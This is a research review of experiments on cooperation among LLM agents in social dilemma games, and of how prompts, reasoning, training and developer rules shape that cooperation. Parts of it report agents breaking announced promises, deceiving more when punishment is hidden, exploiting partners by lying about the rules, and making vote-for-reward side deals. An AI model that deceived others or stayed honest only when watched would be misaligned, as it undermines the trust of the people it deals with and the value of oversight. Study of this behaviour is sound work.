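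Contributions do fall over the rounds with some models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents play ten rounds, with each agent either contributing 10 tokens or keeping them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large contributed about 40% to 60% of the time at first, then less and less often. They contributed more when the multiplier was higher, as people do.

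### Learning algorithms and the same incentives

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so some resemblance to people is unsurprising, but an agent can also react to incentives as people do without having learned anything from them. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared them with people in the same games. A Q-learning algorithm estimates what each action will earn in the long run after each possible outcome of the previous round, and adjusts the estimate as payoffs come in. Most of the factors that make people cooperate more had the same effect on the algorithms, including higher payoffs for mutual cooperation and more weight on future payoffs.

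The algorithms used different strategies from people, though. People who cooperated mostly played tit-for-tat or a grim trigger. The algorithms also played tit-for-tat, but hardly ever the grim trigger. Many played "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round. Others cooperated only if both players had just defected, so two of them playing each other alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

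A revised version, *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to the differences between people and algorithms. With the standard settings, people cooperated more in all 12 games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one game, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms 0.35% of the time, although the payoffs and the chance of another round were high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. The type of strategy the algorithms learned also depended on their training partners, which a developer can choose. When they trained with changing partners in larger groups, the alternating strategy disappeared and the grim trigger became common.

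The 2024 version also tested ChatGPT, which showed nearly the reverse pattern. It used familiar strategies, such as always cooperating, tit-for-tat and the grim trigger, and in the middle range of payoffs it cooperated about as much as people did. But it hardly responded to changes in the rewards for cooperation or in how much future rounds counted. In a later test of five deployed models, contributions also didn't change with the stakes.

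### How well the human labels hold up

Three models appear in both Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game and Affonso's set of games, so comparing their results is a rough test of whether a model behaves the same way when the game changes.

| Model | Share of tokens contributed in the game with sanctions | Cooperation rate in Affonso's games |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 50.3% |
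| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 31.0% |

Llama was the most generous of all the models in one experiment and the least cooperative of these three in the other. Some of the difference must come from the sanctions and from Affonso's less cooperative opponents. A conditional cooperator would also give less among defectors, so different averages alone don't rule out a stable type. But a conditional cooperator wouldn't cooperate more after defection than after cooperation, as Llama did in Affonso's games.

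The evidence on whether wording changes behavior is mixed. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their prompt as a story and varied the game's parameters, Llama kept cooperating and o1-mini kept defecting. Huynh and colleagues found that contributions fell faster in Vietnamese than in English, with the same rules and payoffs. Among agents told to be cooperative, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages. Agents told to be selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time, but this isn't evidence against types, because the instruction changed the agents' goal, not just the wording.

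Changing partners had little effect on most models, or the opposite of its effect on people. This counts against calling these models conditional cooperators in the full human sense, because people seem to consider whether a partner will be there to respond.

None of these experiments assigned a type to an agent and then used it to predict what would happen in a new mixed group, as Burlando and Guala did with people. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) describes a method that builds profiles of 3,691 people from 366 differently designed public goods games and has a language model use the profiles to simulate games with new designs. It evaluates the simulations by the group's earnings, on a scale from what the group would earn if nobody contributed to what it would earn if everybody did. Researchers could profile AI agents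 in the same way and check the predictions against real groups of agents.

There is still a reasonable case for the human labels. Most of Affonso's models reciprocated to some degree, and Teo's largest model responded to others about as strongly as people do. Copies of Llama 4 differ little from one another, which makes the model a poor stand-in for a human population but should also make it easier to predict. If the prompt and the game stay the same, one copy's behavior is a better guide to another copy's than one person's is to another person's. The label "conditional cooperator" therefore seems useful for describing how a particular model responded to a particular prompt in a particular game. It is much less reliable as a description of the model itself, and "free-rider" is even less reliable when it only means that an agent gave little.

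Even an accurate label leaves out much of what a deployer needs to know. In the earlier example, an agent that gives 2 tokens plus 0.6 for each token the others give on average is a conditional cooperator, and so is one that gives 6 tokens plus the same 0.6 rate. In a group with one free-rider, four copies of the first agent would each end up giving about 3.6 tokens, while four copies of the second would each give about 10.9.

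## Changing an agent's cooperation by training, written rules and instructions

A deployer may want to change how a model plays. The best evidence on how to do this comes from experiments that keep the model and the game the same and change one thing, such as the prompt, the amount of reasoning or the training reward.

### Role prompts

The easiest change is to add a few words to the prompt. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with prompts that cast the model as altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against several kinds of partner. It also played the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split.

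The prompts worked to some extent, and best in the dictator game, where the model only had to turn a description such as "selfish" into an amount to give. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative character showed some signs of reciprocating. Altruistic behaviour appeared only in the later of the two GPT-3.5 versions.

Phelps and Russell also describe similar tests on other early models. In an experiment by Horton, sentences such as "You only care about your own payoff" had the expected effect on newer versions of GPT-3 but none on older ones. Lorè and colleagues changed only the setting of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated at close to the maximum rate when the prompt described two friends seeking a compromise, and at close to the minimum in other settings, such as a meeting between the heads of two firms. A deployer can therefore change how much a model cooperates without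 mentioning cooperation, and perhaps without intending to.

Nobody seems to have tested the four role prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later evidence comes from Huynh and colleagues' game, where a deployer could make an agent selfish more reliably than they could make it cooperative.

A prompt can also describe what is at stake without telling the model what to do. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gave the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game a moral context. In one version, contributions paid for the protection of users. Models often failed to act on the context, particularly when the moral choice lowered their payoff. According to a summary in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), GPT-4o mini behaved most morally and Qwen3-235B least, and no model consistently behaved morally when its incentives favored doing otherwise.

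### Reasoning before choosing

A deployer can often decide how long a model reasons before it answers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who compared different models, and Affonso, who ran tests within single models, got conflicting results on whether this affects cooperation. Li and Shirado (2025) ran both kinds of test in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. The title refers to an experiment in which people who decided faster cooperated more, though researchers still dispute how to interpret that finding.

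Li and Shirado began with GPT-4o in a one-round public goods game for four players. The model could contribute its whole endowment or keep it. The game doubled all contributions and split them equally among the players, so each token returned 0.5 to its giver. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. They then had it work through the decision in steps. With five or six steps, the contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to review its first answer and decide again lowered the rate by 57.7%.

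GPT-4o wrote the steps itself. In the example that Li and Shirado describe, the model first considered the consequences of each choice and compared them, and the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". This step adds a goal as well as more thought, so some of the fall may come from the content of the steps.

The second test compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. The table shows cooperation rates without and then with built-in reasoning, and the average share of the money each model gave away in the dictator game.

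| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then its Thinking version | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the same model with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

The drop is very large in the first two rows, but those rows compare separate models, which may differ in more than reasoning. Only the last row compares a single model with and without reasoning. Its cooperation fell by 4 to 6 percentage points with reasoning on, much closer to Affonso's results.

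Reasoning could also lower cooperation just by helping a model understand the payoffs. These games last one round, so a player who wants only points should defect, and a model that answers without reasoning may not have worked this out. The dictator game helps test this explanation because giving money away obviously costs the giver. All four reasoning models gave less there too, so a better grasp of the payoffs probably isn't the whole explanation.

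Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average, about five times the 740 points of all-o1 groups. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at about 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, until the group's overall cooperation rate settled below 50%.

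Within the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. But the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less the group earned. A deployer who compared its agent only with the others in its group would conclude that reasoning had helped and miss the loss to the group.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and models that don't reason are becoming less common. In August 2026, OpenAI removed its guidance for "pre-reasoning models" from the document that sets out how its models should behave, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Many deployers now choose how much a model reasons, and Li and Shirado's first test suggests that what it reasons about may matter as well.

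### Training for points

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. If the reward is the agent's own score in a game, the developer has chosen a selfish objective. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, and standard training led to greedy play in every case. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models cooperated to some extent at first but stopped during training.

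The training method compares each game with others that started under the same conditions. If the agent scored better than average from some point on, training makes its choices at that point more likely. The method treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. As long as the partner's later moves depend little on what the agent does, the agent scores higher in games where it defects more, so it learns to defect. Its partner is a copy that learns the same thing, and both end up with lower scores than if they had cooperated.

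Trust-and-Split, one of the three games, shows how this lowers scores. Two players divide ten coins each round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, so one scores 50 points and the other 5, an average of 27.5. If the player with the winning hand takes all ten, the average is 50. The greedy agents honestly told each other their hands but then both asked for all ten coins.

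#### Rewarding the group's total

An obvious remedy is to reward each agent for the two players' combined points. With Axelrod's payoffs, the reward is then 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. An agent always gets a higher reward by cooperating, whether its partner cooperates (6 instead of 5) or defects (5 instead of 2). But this also means the agent has no incentive to stop cooperating with a partner that exploits it.

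Piche and colleagues trained agents on this reward too. The agents did almost perfectly with each other in Trust-and-Split and very badly against greedy agents.

| Pair in Trust-and-Split | First agent's points per round | Second agent's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total-reward and total-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Total-reward and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
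| Advantage Alignment and total-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

#### Training an agent to reciprocate

The last three rows show a method called Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues adapted from work on much smaller networks. It keeps the agent's own points as the reward but changes how the agent learns from them. Standard training strengthens a move according to its advantage, which is how much better the agent did after the move than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner:

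weight of a move = A₁ + βγ × A₂ × H.

A₁ is the move's advantage for the agent, and A₂ is its advantage for the partner. H is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages in the same game, with recent ones counting most. The developer chooses β, the strength of the extra term, and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose βγ is 1, and a move leaves the agent 1 point worse off than expected and its partner 2 points better off. If the game has gone well for the agent, with H = 1, the weight is −1 + 2 = 1, and the agent becomes more likely to make such moves. If the game has gone badly, with H = −1, the weight is −1 − 2 = −3, and the agent becomes less likely to make them. So the agent learns to be generous when it has done well but not when it has done badly, without anyone writing a rule such as tit-for-tat.

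The resulting agents cooperated with each other in all three games, though not perfectly. Against an agent that always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, they lost only the first round. They also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. In Trust-and-Split, an Advantage Alignment agent earned 26.2 points against a greedy partner, almost as much as a greedy agent would have. An owner who uses one instead of a greedy agent therefore loses little against greedy partners and gains a lot with partners willing to cooperate.

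Piche and colleagues also tried prompting an untrained model to behave the same way. The prompted model played something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not cooperate as reliably in the two games about dividing items. Instructions may be enough when the cooperative move has an obvious label, but may work less well when the agent has to work out what cooperating means.

#### Partners that learn to exploit

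An agent can do well against greedy partners and still have undiscovered weaknesses. To look for them, Piche and colleagues kept one agent fixed and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against it. When the fixed agent was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, a much smaller model began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-5 Nano was similarly vulnerable, though this result comes from one run. When the fixed agent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate because nothing else earned it more.

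The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, so a developer would have to test each trained agent before releasing it. The successful agents all came from the Qwen 2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues tried Olmo 3 with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. Training also requires the partner's advantages, which a developer has when the partner is a copy of the agent but would not normally have for a competitor's agent.

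All the games had two players, so an agent could punish a defector without hurting anyone else. These results don't show that the trained agents would keep a larger group cooperating.

### Whether training carries over to other games

A developer can't train an agent on every dilemma it will face, so what the agent learns in one game has to carry over to others. Tennant and colleagues trained language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a utilitarian moral reward, which depends on an action's consequences, and a deontological one, which depends on the action itself. A deontological reward could penalise defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. Unlike a reward based on the group's total payoff, it would not discourage the agent from defecting against a defector.

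In one study, a model trained on one game carried its behaviour over to other games of the same kind. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how much generalisation this shows, because the test games resembled the training game and the training was long. It also criticises the study for rewarding only the model's final choices, which makes it harder to see how the model reached them.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), Lu, Chen and Hansen fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked answers instead of using rewards. The answers were calculated from what two types of player would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. One type cared only about its own payoff. The other, known in economics as *homo moralis*, gave some weight to what would happen if the other player acted the same way. With Axelrod's payoffs, such a player cooperates with a cooperator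 if that weight is at least one half. This method lets a developer choose an agent's type from a formula, but it ties the training examples to one game and to fixed assumptions about how others behave.

*Pedagogical Games* makes the strongest claim that training carries over to other settings. A model trained with moral rewards on games that contained only numbers took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only when the training game was a repeated public goods game matched to the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect. If this holds up, the prisoner's dilemma, which most of the training studies have used, may be the wrong game for teaching cooperation.

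More practice can also make agents do worse. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that taking agents through a curriculum of increasingly complex games reduced their payoffs by 27.4% in a repeated public goods game with punishment. A much simpler change worked better in a four-player stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others do the same. Letting each agent send a single word before choosing raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. However, a stag hunt is easier to solve by talking than a public goods game, because a stag hunt player who expects the others to cooperate has no reason to defect.

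### What developers' published rules say about other agents

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published in January 2026, in training and to inform the public. Anthropic writes that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude may not always live up to it.

Under the constitution, Claude acts for its "principals", who are Anthropic, the deployer (which the text calls the operator) and the user. An agent negotiating for another person is not a principal, even if it is also a copy of Claude. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation but should not represent its interests. It does not have to follow instructions from non-principal agents. It should be courteous to those that are courteous in return, and may treat clearly hostile ones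 with suspicion.

This behaviour is conditional, but it concerns manners and trust, and an agent can be courteous while keeping all its tokens. More general passages bear on conflicts between a user and a group. Anthropic wants Claude's work to benefit society as well as its principals, and it wants Claude to still care about the wellbeing of people it doesn't act for. If a deployer and a user disagree, Claude should generally follow the deployer, unless this would significantly harm third parties. Free-riding in a small public goods game would hardly count as significant harm. On the most natural reading, an agent with no other instructions should look after its user's money and use its judgement about the rest.

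OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its core is a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's own instructions first, then the developer's and then the user's (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*). (OpenAI's "developer" is a firm that builds on its models, which this report calls a deployer.) Someone else's agent is none of these three, so a request from it presumably doesn't count as an instruction. Under the October 2025 version of the spec (OpenAI, 2025), models should obey deployers and users except in specific categories, such as instructions that would cause harm.

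OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company intends its models to work for the user's benefit and not for OpenAI's revenue. The company also wants agents that fill in details on their own to control their side effects carefully. A loss to the other members of a group could be such a side effect, but the principle is too general to determine how many tokens an agent should contribute. OpenAI revised the spec in August 2026, and its summary of the main changes doesn't mention other agents.

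None of the game experiments described so far links either text to how a model plays, and Affonso's suggestion about constitutional AI remains untested. Researchers could test the link by training two copies of one model, one with the relevant passages and one without, and having both play the same games. Until someone does this, the documents are evidence only of what developers want their agents to do.

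### When contributing costs the user money

In the five-player game described at the beginning, an agent that contributes everything gives up 13.6 of its user's tokens to benefit the group. If every agent puts its own user first, all the users lose out. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) warns of this kind of outcome even when each agent serves its user faithfully.

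The conflict is weaker when the game continues and the others reciprocate, because contributing may then benefit the user too. Otherwise, an agent that contributes gives away its user's money.

A deployer with several customers in the same group faces different incentives from any one of them. If its agents represent three of the five players, each token that one of them contributes returns 0.32 to each customer, or 0.96 in total, slightly less than the token contributed. With four customers, the total is 1.28, so the deployer would raise their combined earnings by having all four agents contribute, although each customer would still do better if their own agent alone kept its tokens. A developer whose model serves all five players would count the full return of 1.6.

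This gives large deployers and developers a reason to build in cooperation, but it doesn't settle whether they may do so at a particular user's expense. A user who would have agreed to contribute if the others did has little to complain about, but one who wanted the agent to earn as much as possible has good reason to object, especially if nobody told them it wouldn't. Anthropic wants Claude to help as well as it can or else make clear where it is holding back, which seems to rule out quietly contributing money that the user wanted to keep. The simplest solution is for the deployer to ask users in advance, or at least tell them what the agent will do. But once users know that an agent gives up some of their earnings for the group, they can choose one that doesn't.

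## Mixed groups with managers and elections

When some users switch to more selfish agents, the rest of the group may still be able to protect itself. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this, including messages, a manager who can punish, and elections. The agents played 20 rounds of the same five-player game as before, with 20 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.6.

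The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Alibaba's Qwen Plus. Seyedin and colleagues call them the strongest generally available model from each family, but they ran the games in June 2026, when newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were already in use. The prompt told every agent to maximise its own total earnings, so the results don't show what the models do when they aren't given a goal.

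In games with a manager, one of the five agents is the manager and sees what each agent gave, while the others see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three from another agent, and each token spent on rewards gives another agent three. A free-rider gains 13.6 tokens by keeping everything, so a 5-token punishment, which takes away 15, cancels the gain. The manager pays for the punishment out of its own earnings, but if the free-rider then contributes everything, the manager earns 6.4 tokens more in the next round, so even a selfish manager has a reason to punish.

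### Groups of copies, with and without messages

Each model first played in groups of its own copies. The table shows how often agents cooperated, with their average contribution in brackets.

| Model | No messages, first experiment | No messages, second experiment | Private messages only | Public messages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (16.6) | 100% (20.0) | 100% (19.9) |
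| GPT-4o | 99.7% (9.95) | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (12.4) | 100% (10.0) |
| Gemini | 96% (12.0) | 55.5% (5.6) | 31.5% (3.3) | 99.5% (15.0) | 93% (18.5) |
| DeepSeek | 64% (8.4) | 97% (9.7) | 98% (13.5) | 100% (15.1) | 100% (15.1) |
| Grok | 16% (1.5) | 4.5% (0.4) | 77.5% (12.2) | 95% (19.0) | 95% (19.0) |
| Qwen | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 15.5% (1.2) | 55.5% (5.3) | 62% (5.7) |

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so giving one token counts as much as giving 20. Without messages, Claude and GPT-4o cooperated about 100% of the time but gave only half of their tokens. Public messages doubled Claude's contributions without changing its cooperation rate. The average contribution is a better guide to what the group earns than the cooperation rate is.

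The two columns without messages should match, because the conditions were the same. But Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in the first experiment and 55.5% in the second, while DeepSeek's rate was 33 percentage points higher in the second. The appendix doesn't explain these differences. Chance is a plausible explanation, because the second experiment seems to have been smaller than the paper's main text implies. The text reports five games per condition, or 500 decisions, but 55.5% of 500 is not a whole number. All the rates in that experiment are consistent with 200 decisions, or two games. If cooperation held in one of Gemini's two games and collapsed in the other, its average would be close to 55.5%.

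Public messages had a large enough effect to be convincing. Averaged over the six models, contributions rose from 5.9 tokens without messages to 14.5 with public ones, and every model gave more. With private messages alone, the average was 9.5, and Gemini gave less than it did without messages. Seyedin and colleagues think that public messages create norms while private ones lead to side deals. The difference may also arise because an agent could send only one private message a round, so it could not tell the whole group what to expect.

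#### Broken promises

Agents did not always give what they had announced. Seyedin and colleagues flagged a promise as deceptive if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25%. By this measure, Qwen broke 33.5% of its promises with public messages only and 20.3% with both kinds. Some promises were vague, so a language model estimated the amounts. "I believe in cooperation" could be scored as a promise of about 17.5 tokens, and an agent that then gave 10 would be counted as deceptive.

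In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by having five agents write a private plan, announce a specific action and then act in each of ten rounds. In their public goods game, groups of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all of their announcements in the first round but 10% or fewer by the ninth or tenth, while groups of Llama 4 Maverick kept breaking more than 80%.

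Breaking a promise can benefit the whole group. In another game, five diners split a bill equally, and each can order a cheap or an expensive meal. Llama agents playing with copies of themselves usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points a round, compared with the 2 they would have earned by keeping their word.

### What the manager adds

When Seyedin and colleagues introduced a manager, the cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100% in groups of Grok agents, and from 0% to between 56% and 76% in groups of Qwen agents. They conclude that enforcement "rescues" defectors. But the groups with managers could also send messages, and the groups they were compared with could not. Messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so the manager may have added very little.

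Seyedin and colleagues also put a manager running on one model in charge of four worker agents running on another, with two games for each pairing. Claude workers always contributed something, but they gave an average of 10 tokens under a Qwen manager and 19.9 under a Grok manager. Qwen workers gave an average of 13.4 under GPT-4o, 18.4 under Claude and 19 under Grok. Seyedin and colleagues emphasise that the workers' model determined the cooperation rate. The choice of manager also had a large effect on the group's earnings.

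It is unclear how the managers achieved this. The results list no punishments or rewards for any of these pairings, which suggests that the managers' messages or the possibility of punishment was enough. But the reported group gain is as high as 1,520 tokens, and contributions alone can add only 1,200 over 20 rounds, so the managers may have given rewards that the results leave out.

### One free-rider or two

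Seyedin and colleagues then formed six mixed groups of five agents, with each agent in a group running on a different one of the six models. When the agents could send messages and elect a manager, all six groups cooperated 99% to 100% of the time and gave about 15 to 20 tokens on average. Qwen gave nothing when it played with copies of itself without messages, but it gave 19 tokens on average when it played with four cooperative models in a mixed group. The agents did not know which models the others ran on.

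The researchers repeated this without a manager, again with two games per group, and added a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen.

| Group without a manager | Cooperation rate | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents and one Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| All models except Qwen | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| All except Gemini | 90% | 12.5 |
| All except DeepSeek | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All except Grok | 85.5% | 17.1 |
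| All except GPT-4o | 84% | 16.8 |
| All except Claude | 80.5% | 12.9 |

The mixed groups could send messages whether or not they had a manager, so comparing them tests the manager's effect more fairly than comparing the groups of copies. In the five mixes that included Qwen, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 points lower without a manager.

Four Claude agents kept Qwen contributing without a manager. Only one of the group's 200 decisions was to give nothing. Seyedin and colleagues compare Qwen's conformity to the conditional cooperation found among people. This suggests that "free-rider" is the wrong label for Qwen, because its contributions seem to depend on what the others give. Like free-riders, copies of a conditional cooperator would give nothing if none of them gave first.

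In the four mixes that contained both Qwen and Grok, those two agents' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperative agents can contain one defector but not two. In the five-player game, two free-riders are also enough to leave contributors worse off than if nobody gave anything. This may be the point at which cooperation breaks down, but the researchers did not test that.

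The details don't fit this interpretation well. A free-rider gains 13.6 tokens regardless of how many others free-ride, so Qwen and Grok had no extra reason to stop when both were present. The contributors don't seem to have given up first either, at least in the mix without GPT-4o. That mix had an average contribution of 16.8 tokens and a cooperation rate of 84%, which means that agents gave all 20 tokens whenever they gave anything.

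The mix without Grok also weakens the claim that a group can restrain one defector. Qwen was its only likely free-rider, and cooperation still fell to 85.5%. If the other four always contributed, Qwen kept its tokens in nearly three-quarters of the rounds. Four copies of Claude may have been better at keeping Qwen cooperative than four different models.

Raising the multiplier to 2 would directly test whether contributors' losses determine how many free-riders a group can cope with. Contributors would then earn 24 tokens with two free-riders and fall below 20 only with three, so if their losses are decisive, groups should be able to cope with two.

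#### Who loses in a mixed group

A group's average score does not show which agents are worse off. In Shi and colleagues' dining game, a single Llama agent grouped with four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. With four GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent earned 0.82 and the others earned 2.37 each. If everyone had ordered the expensive meal, each agent would have earned 2.

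Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how models treat announcements. Llama ordered the cheap meal when the other models announced that they would, but those models then ordered the expensive one. Llama lost even more when it announced last, after seeing the others' announcements. The gaps were much smaller in the public goods game, at most 0.45 points. A deployer who chose Llama because it does well among copies of itself would not have seen the risk in mixed groups.

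### Small models in a changing network

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) also compared single-model groups with mixed groups, but used four small open models and had no managers or messages. Eight agents started with a dollar each and played 16 rounds on a network. An agent that cooperated paid 5 cents for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. Agents could then drop connections or add new ones. In the mixed groups, each model controlled two of the eight agents.

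The experiment used three types of starting network. The table averages the published cooperation rates over them.

| Model | With its own copies | In mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3 | 95% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 | 47% | 59% |
| Phi-3 | 38% | 32% |
| Average | 70% | 71% |

Gemma was the only model that became clearly more cooperative in mixed groups, and most of its increase came from one type of network, where its cooperation rate rose from 19% to 44%. Phi-3 did not conform to its more cooperative partners. Overall, the mixed groups cooperated at about the average of the models' separate rates. In the hierarchical game, by contrast, almost all the mixed groups with managers converged on full participation.

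The lack of messages or the smaller majority could explain the difference, since only half of the agents ran on the two reliably cooperative models. The small models may also have misunderstood the game. Telling them to maximise their own wealth raised cooperation from 65% to 89%, even though cooperating always costs money in the current round. Cooperating could be a sensible way to keep partners, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agents reasoned this way. Fardnia and colleagues averaged over several runs but didn't report how many there were or how much the results varied.

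### Pay, hidden punishment and model names

In one experiment, Seyedin and colleagues paid the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round and counted how often agents offered each other private deals.

| Model | Deal offers per 100 decisions, no salary | With a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

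The researchers describe these offers as trading votes for rewards and compare them to corruption. But of the four examples they print, only Claude's mentions a vote. The other three propose coordinating contributions, which could help the whole group. For example, Qwen offers to give 10 tokens if the other agent does the same. Nobody has checked the categories against human judgement. Seeking the manager's job also follows the prompt, since five rounds as manager bring in 25 extra tokens. Both sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

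Another experiment made punishments less visible. Normally, everyone saw whom the manager had punished and why. With hidden punishment, only the target knew. With anonymous punishment, the target saw a loss but got no explanation. Claude's deception rate rose from 0% to 0.6% with hidden punishment and 2% with anonymous punishment, while Grok's rose from 0% to 2.6% and 4.3%, respectively. GPT-4o's reached 2.4% with anonymous punishment, DeepSeek's stayed at 0%, and Qwen's stayed above 21%.

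Seyedin and colleagues take this as evidence that honesty depends on being watched. However, they warn against relying on differences of a few percentage points, and most of the differences here are that small. Gemini had the largest increase, from 4.2% to 11.3% with hidden punishment, but the paper's description of the experiment doesn't list any hidden-punishment games for Gemini or DeepSeek. Anonymous punishment also hid little, because only the manager could punish.

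Telling agents which models they were playing with made no difference. This was a weak test, because the groups had an elected manager and already cooperated almost all the time. For similar reasons, it is hard to conclude much from a further experiment in which agents were told that the others were people, AI systems or a mixture. Most models cooperated at least 96% of the time whatever they were told. Groups of Qwen agents cooperated 88.5% to 96.5% of the time in that experiment but at most 76% in the earlier one with managers, another sign that results vary a lot between runs.

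*The AI in the Mirror* told models that they were playing a public goods game against themselves, although their opponent was a different model. This changed their contributions by up to about 4 points out of 10, compared with games in which they were told the opponent was "another AI agent". When told they were playing themselves, three of the four models generally gave less if the prompt asked them to prioritise the common good and more if it asked them to prioritise their own payoff. When neither player had such an instruction, the average change was about half a point or less.

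The effect also shrank when the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped asking for reasoning and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round. The largest average change was then about 1.3 points. So deployers can't assume that revealing model names is harmless, but the effect seems to depend heavily on the rest of the prompt.

### Why elections rarely changed the manager

Agents in the hierarchical game voted for a manager every five rounds. The incumbent defended its record, all the candidates gave speeches, and whoever got the most votes won. Groups of copies kept their manager in all 27 elections. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48 elections, and each time the role passed between Claude and Grok.

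Seyedin and colleagues explain that incumbents survive because challengers split the opposition vote. If three of the five agents vote for three different challengers, the incumbent wins with only two votes. This doesn't explain why only mixed groups ever replaced a manager. A likely reason is that copies of a model offer voters little choice, since any replacement would probably manage in much the same way. The difference could also be due to chance. If groups of copies replaced managers as often as mixed groups did, they would have about a one-in-ten chance of going 27 elections without a change.

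Keeping the manager is not necessarily a failure either, because nearly all of these groups were already cooperating and most voters had little reason to want a change.

Elections had a clearer effect when the candidates differed by design. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much. Candidates had personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, and each proposed a policy for the group. Elected leaders could persuade the others but could not punish them. Groups with elected leaders earned 55.4% more than groups without leaders and 16.7% more than groups with permanent leaders.

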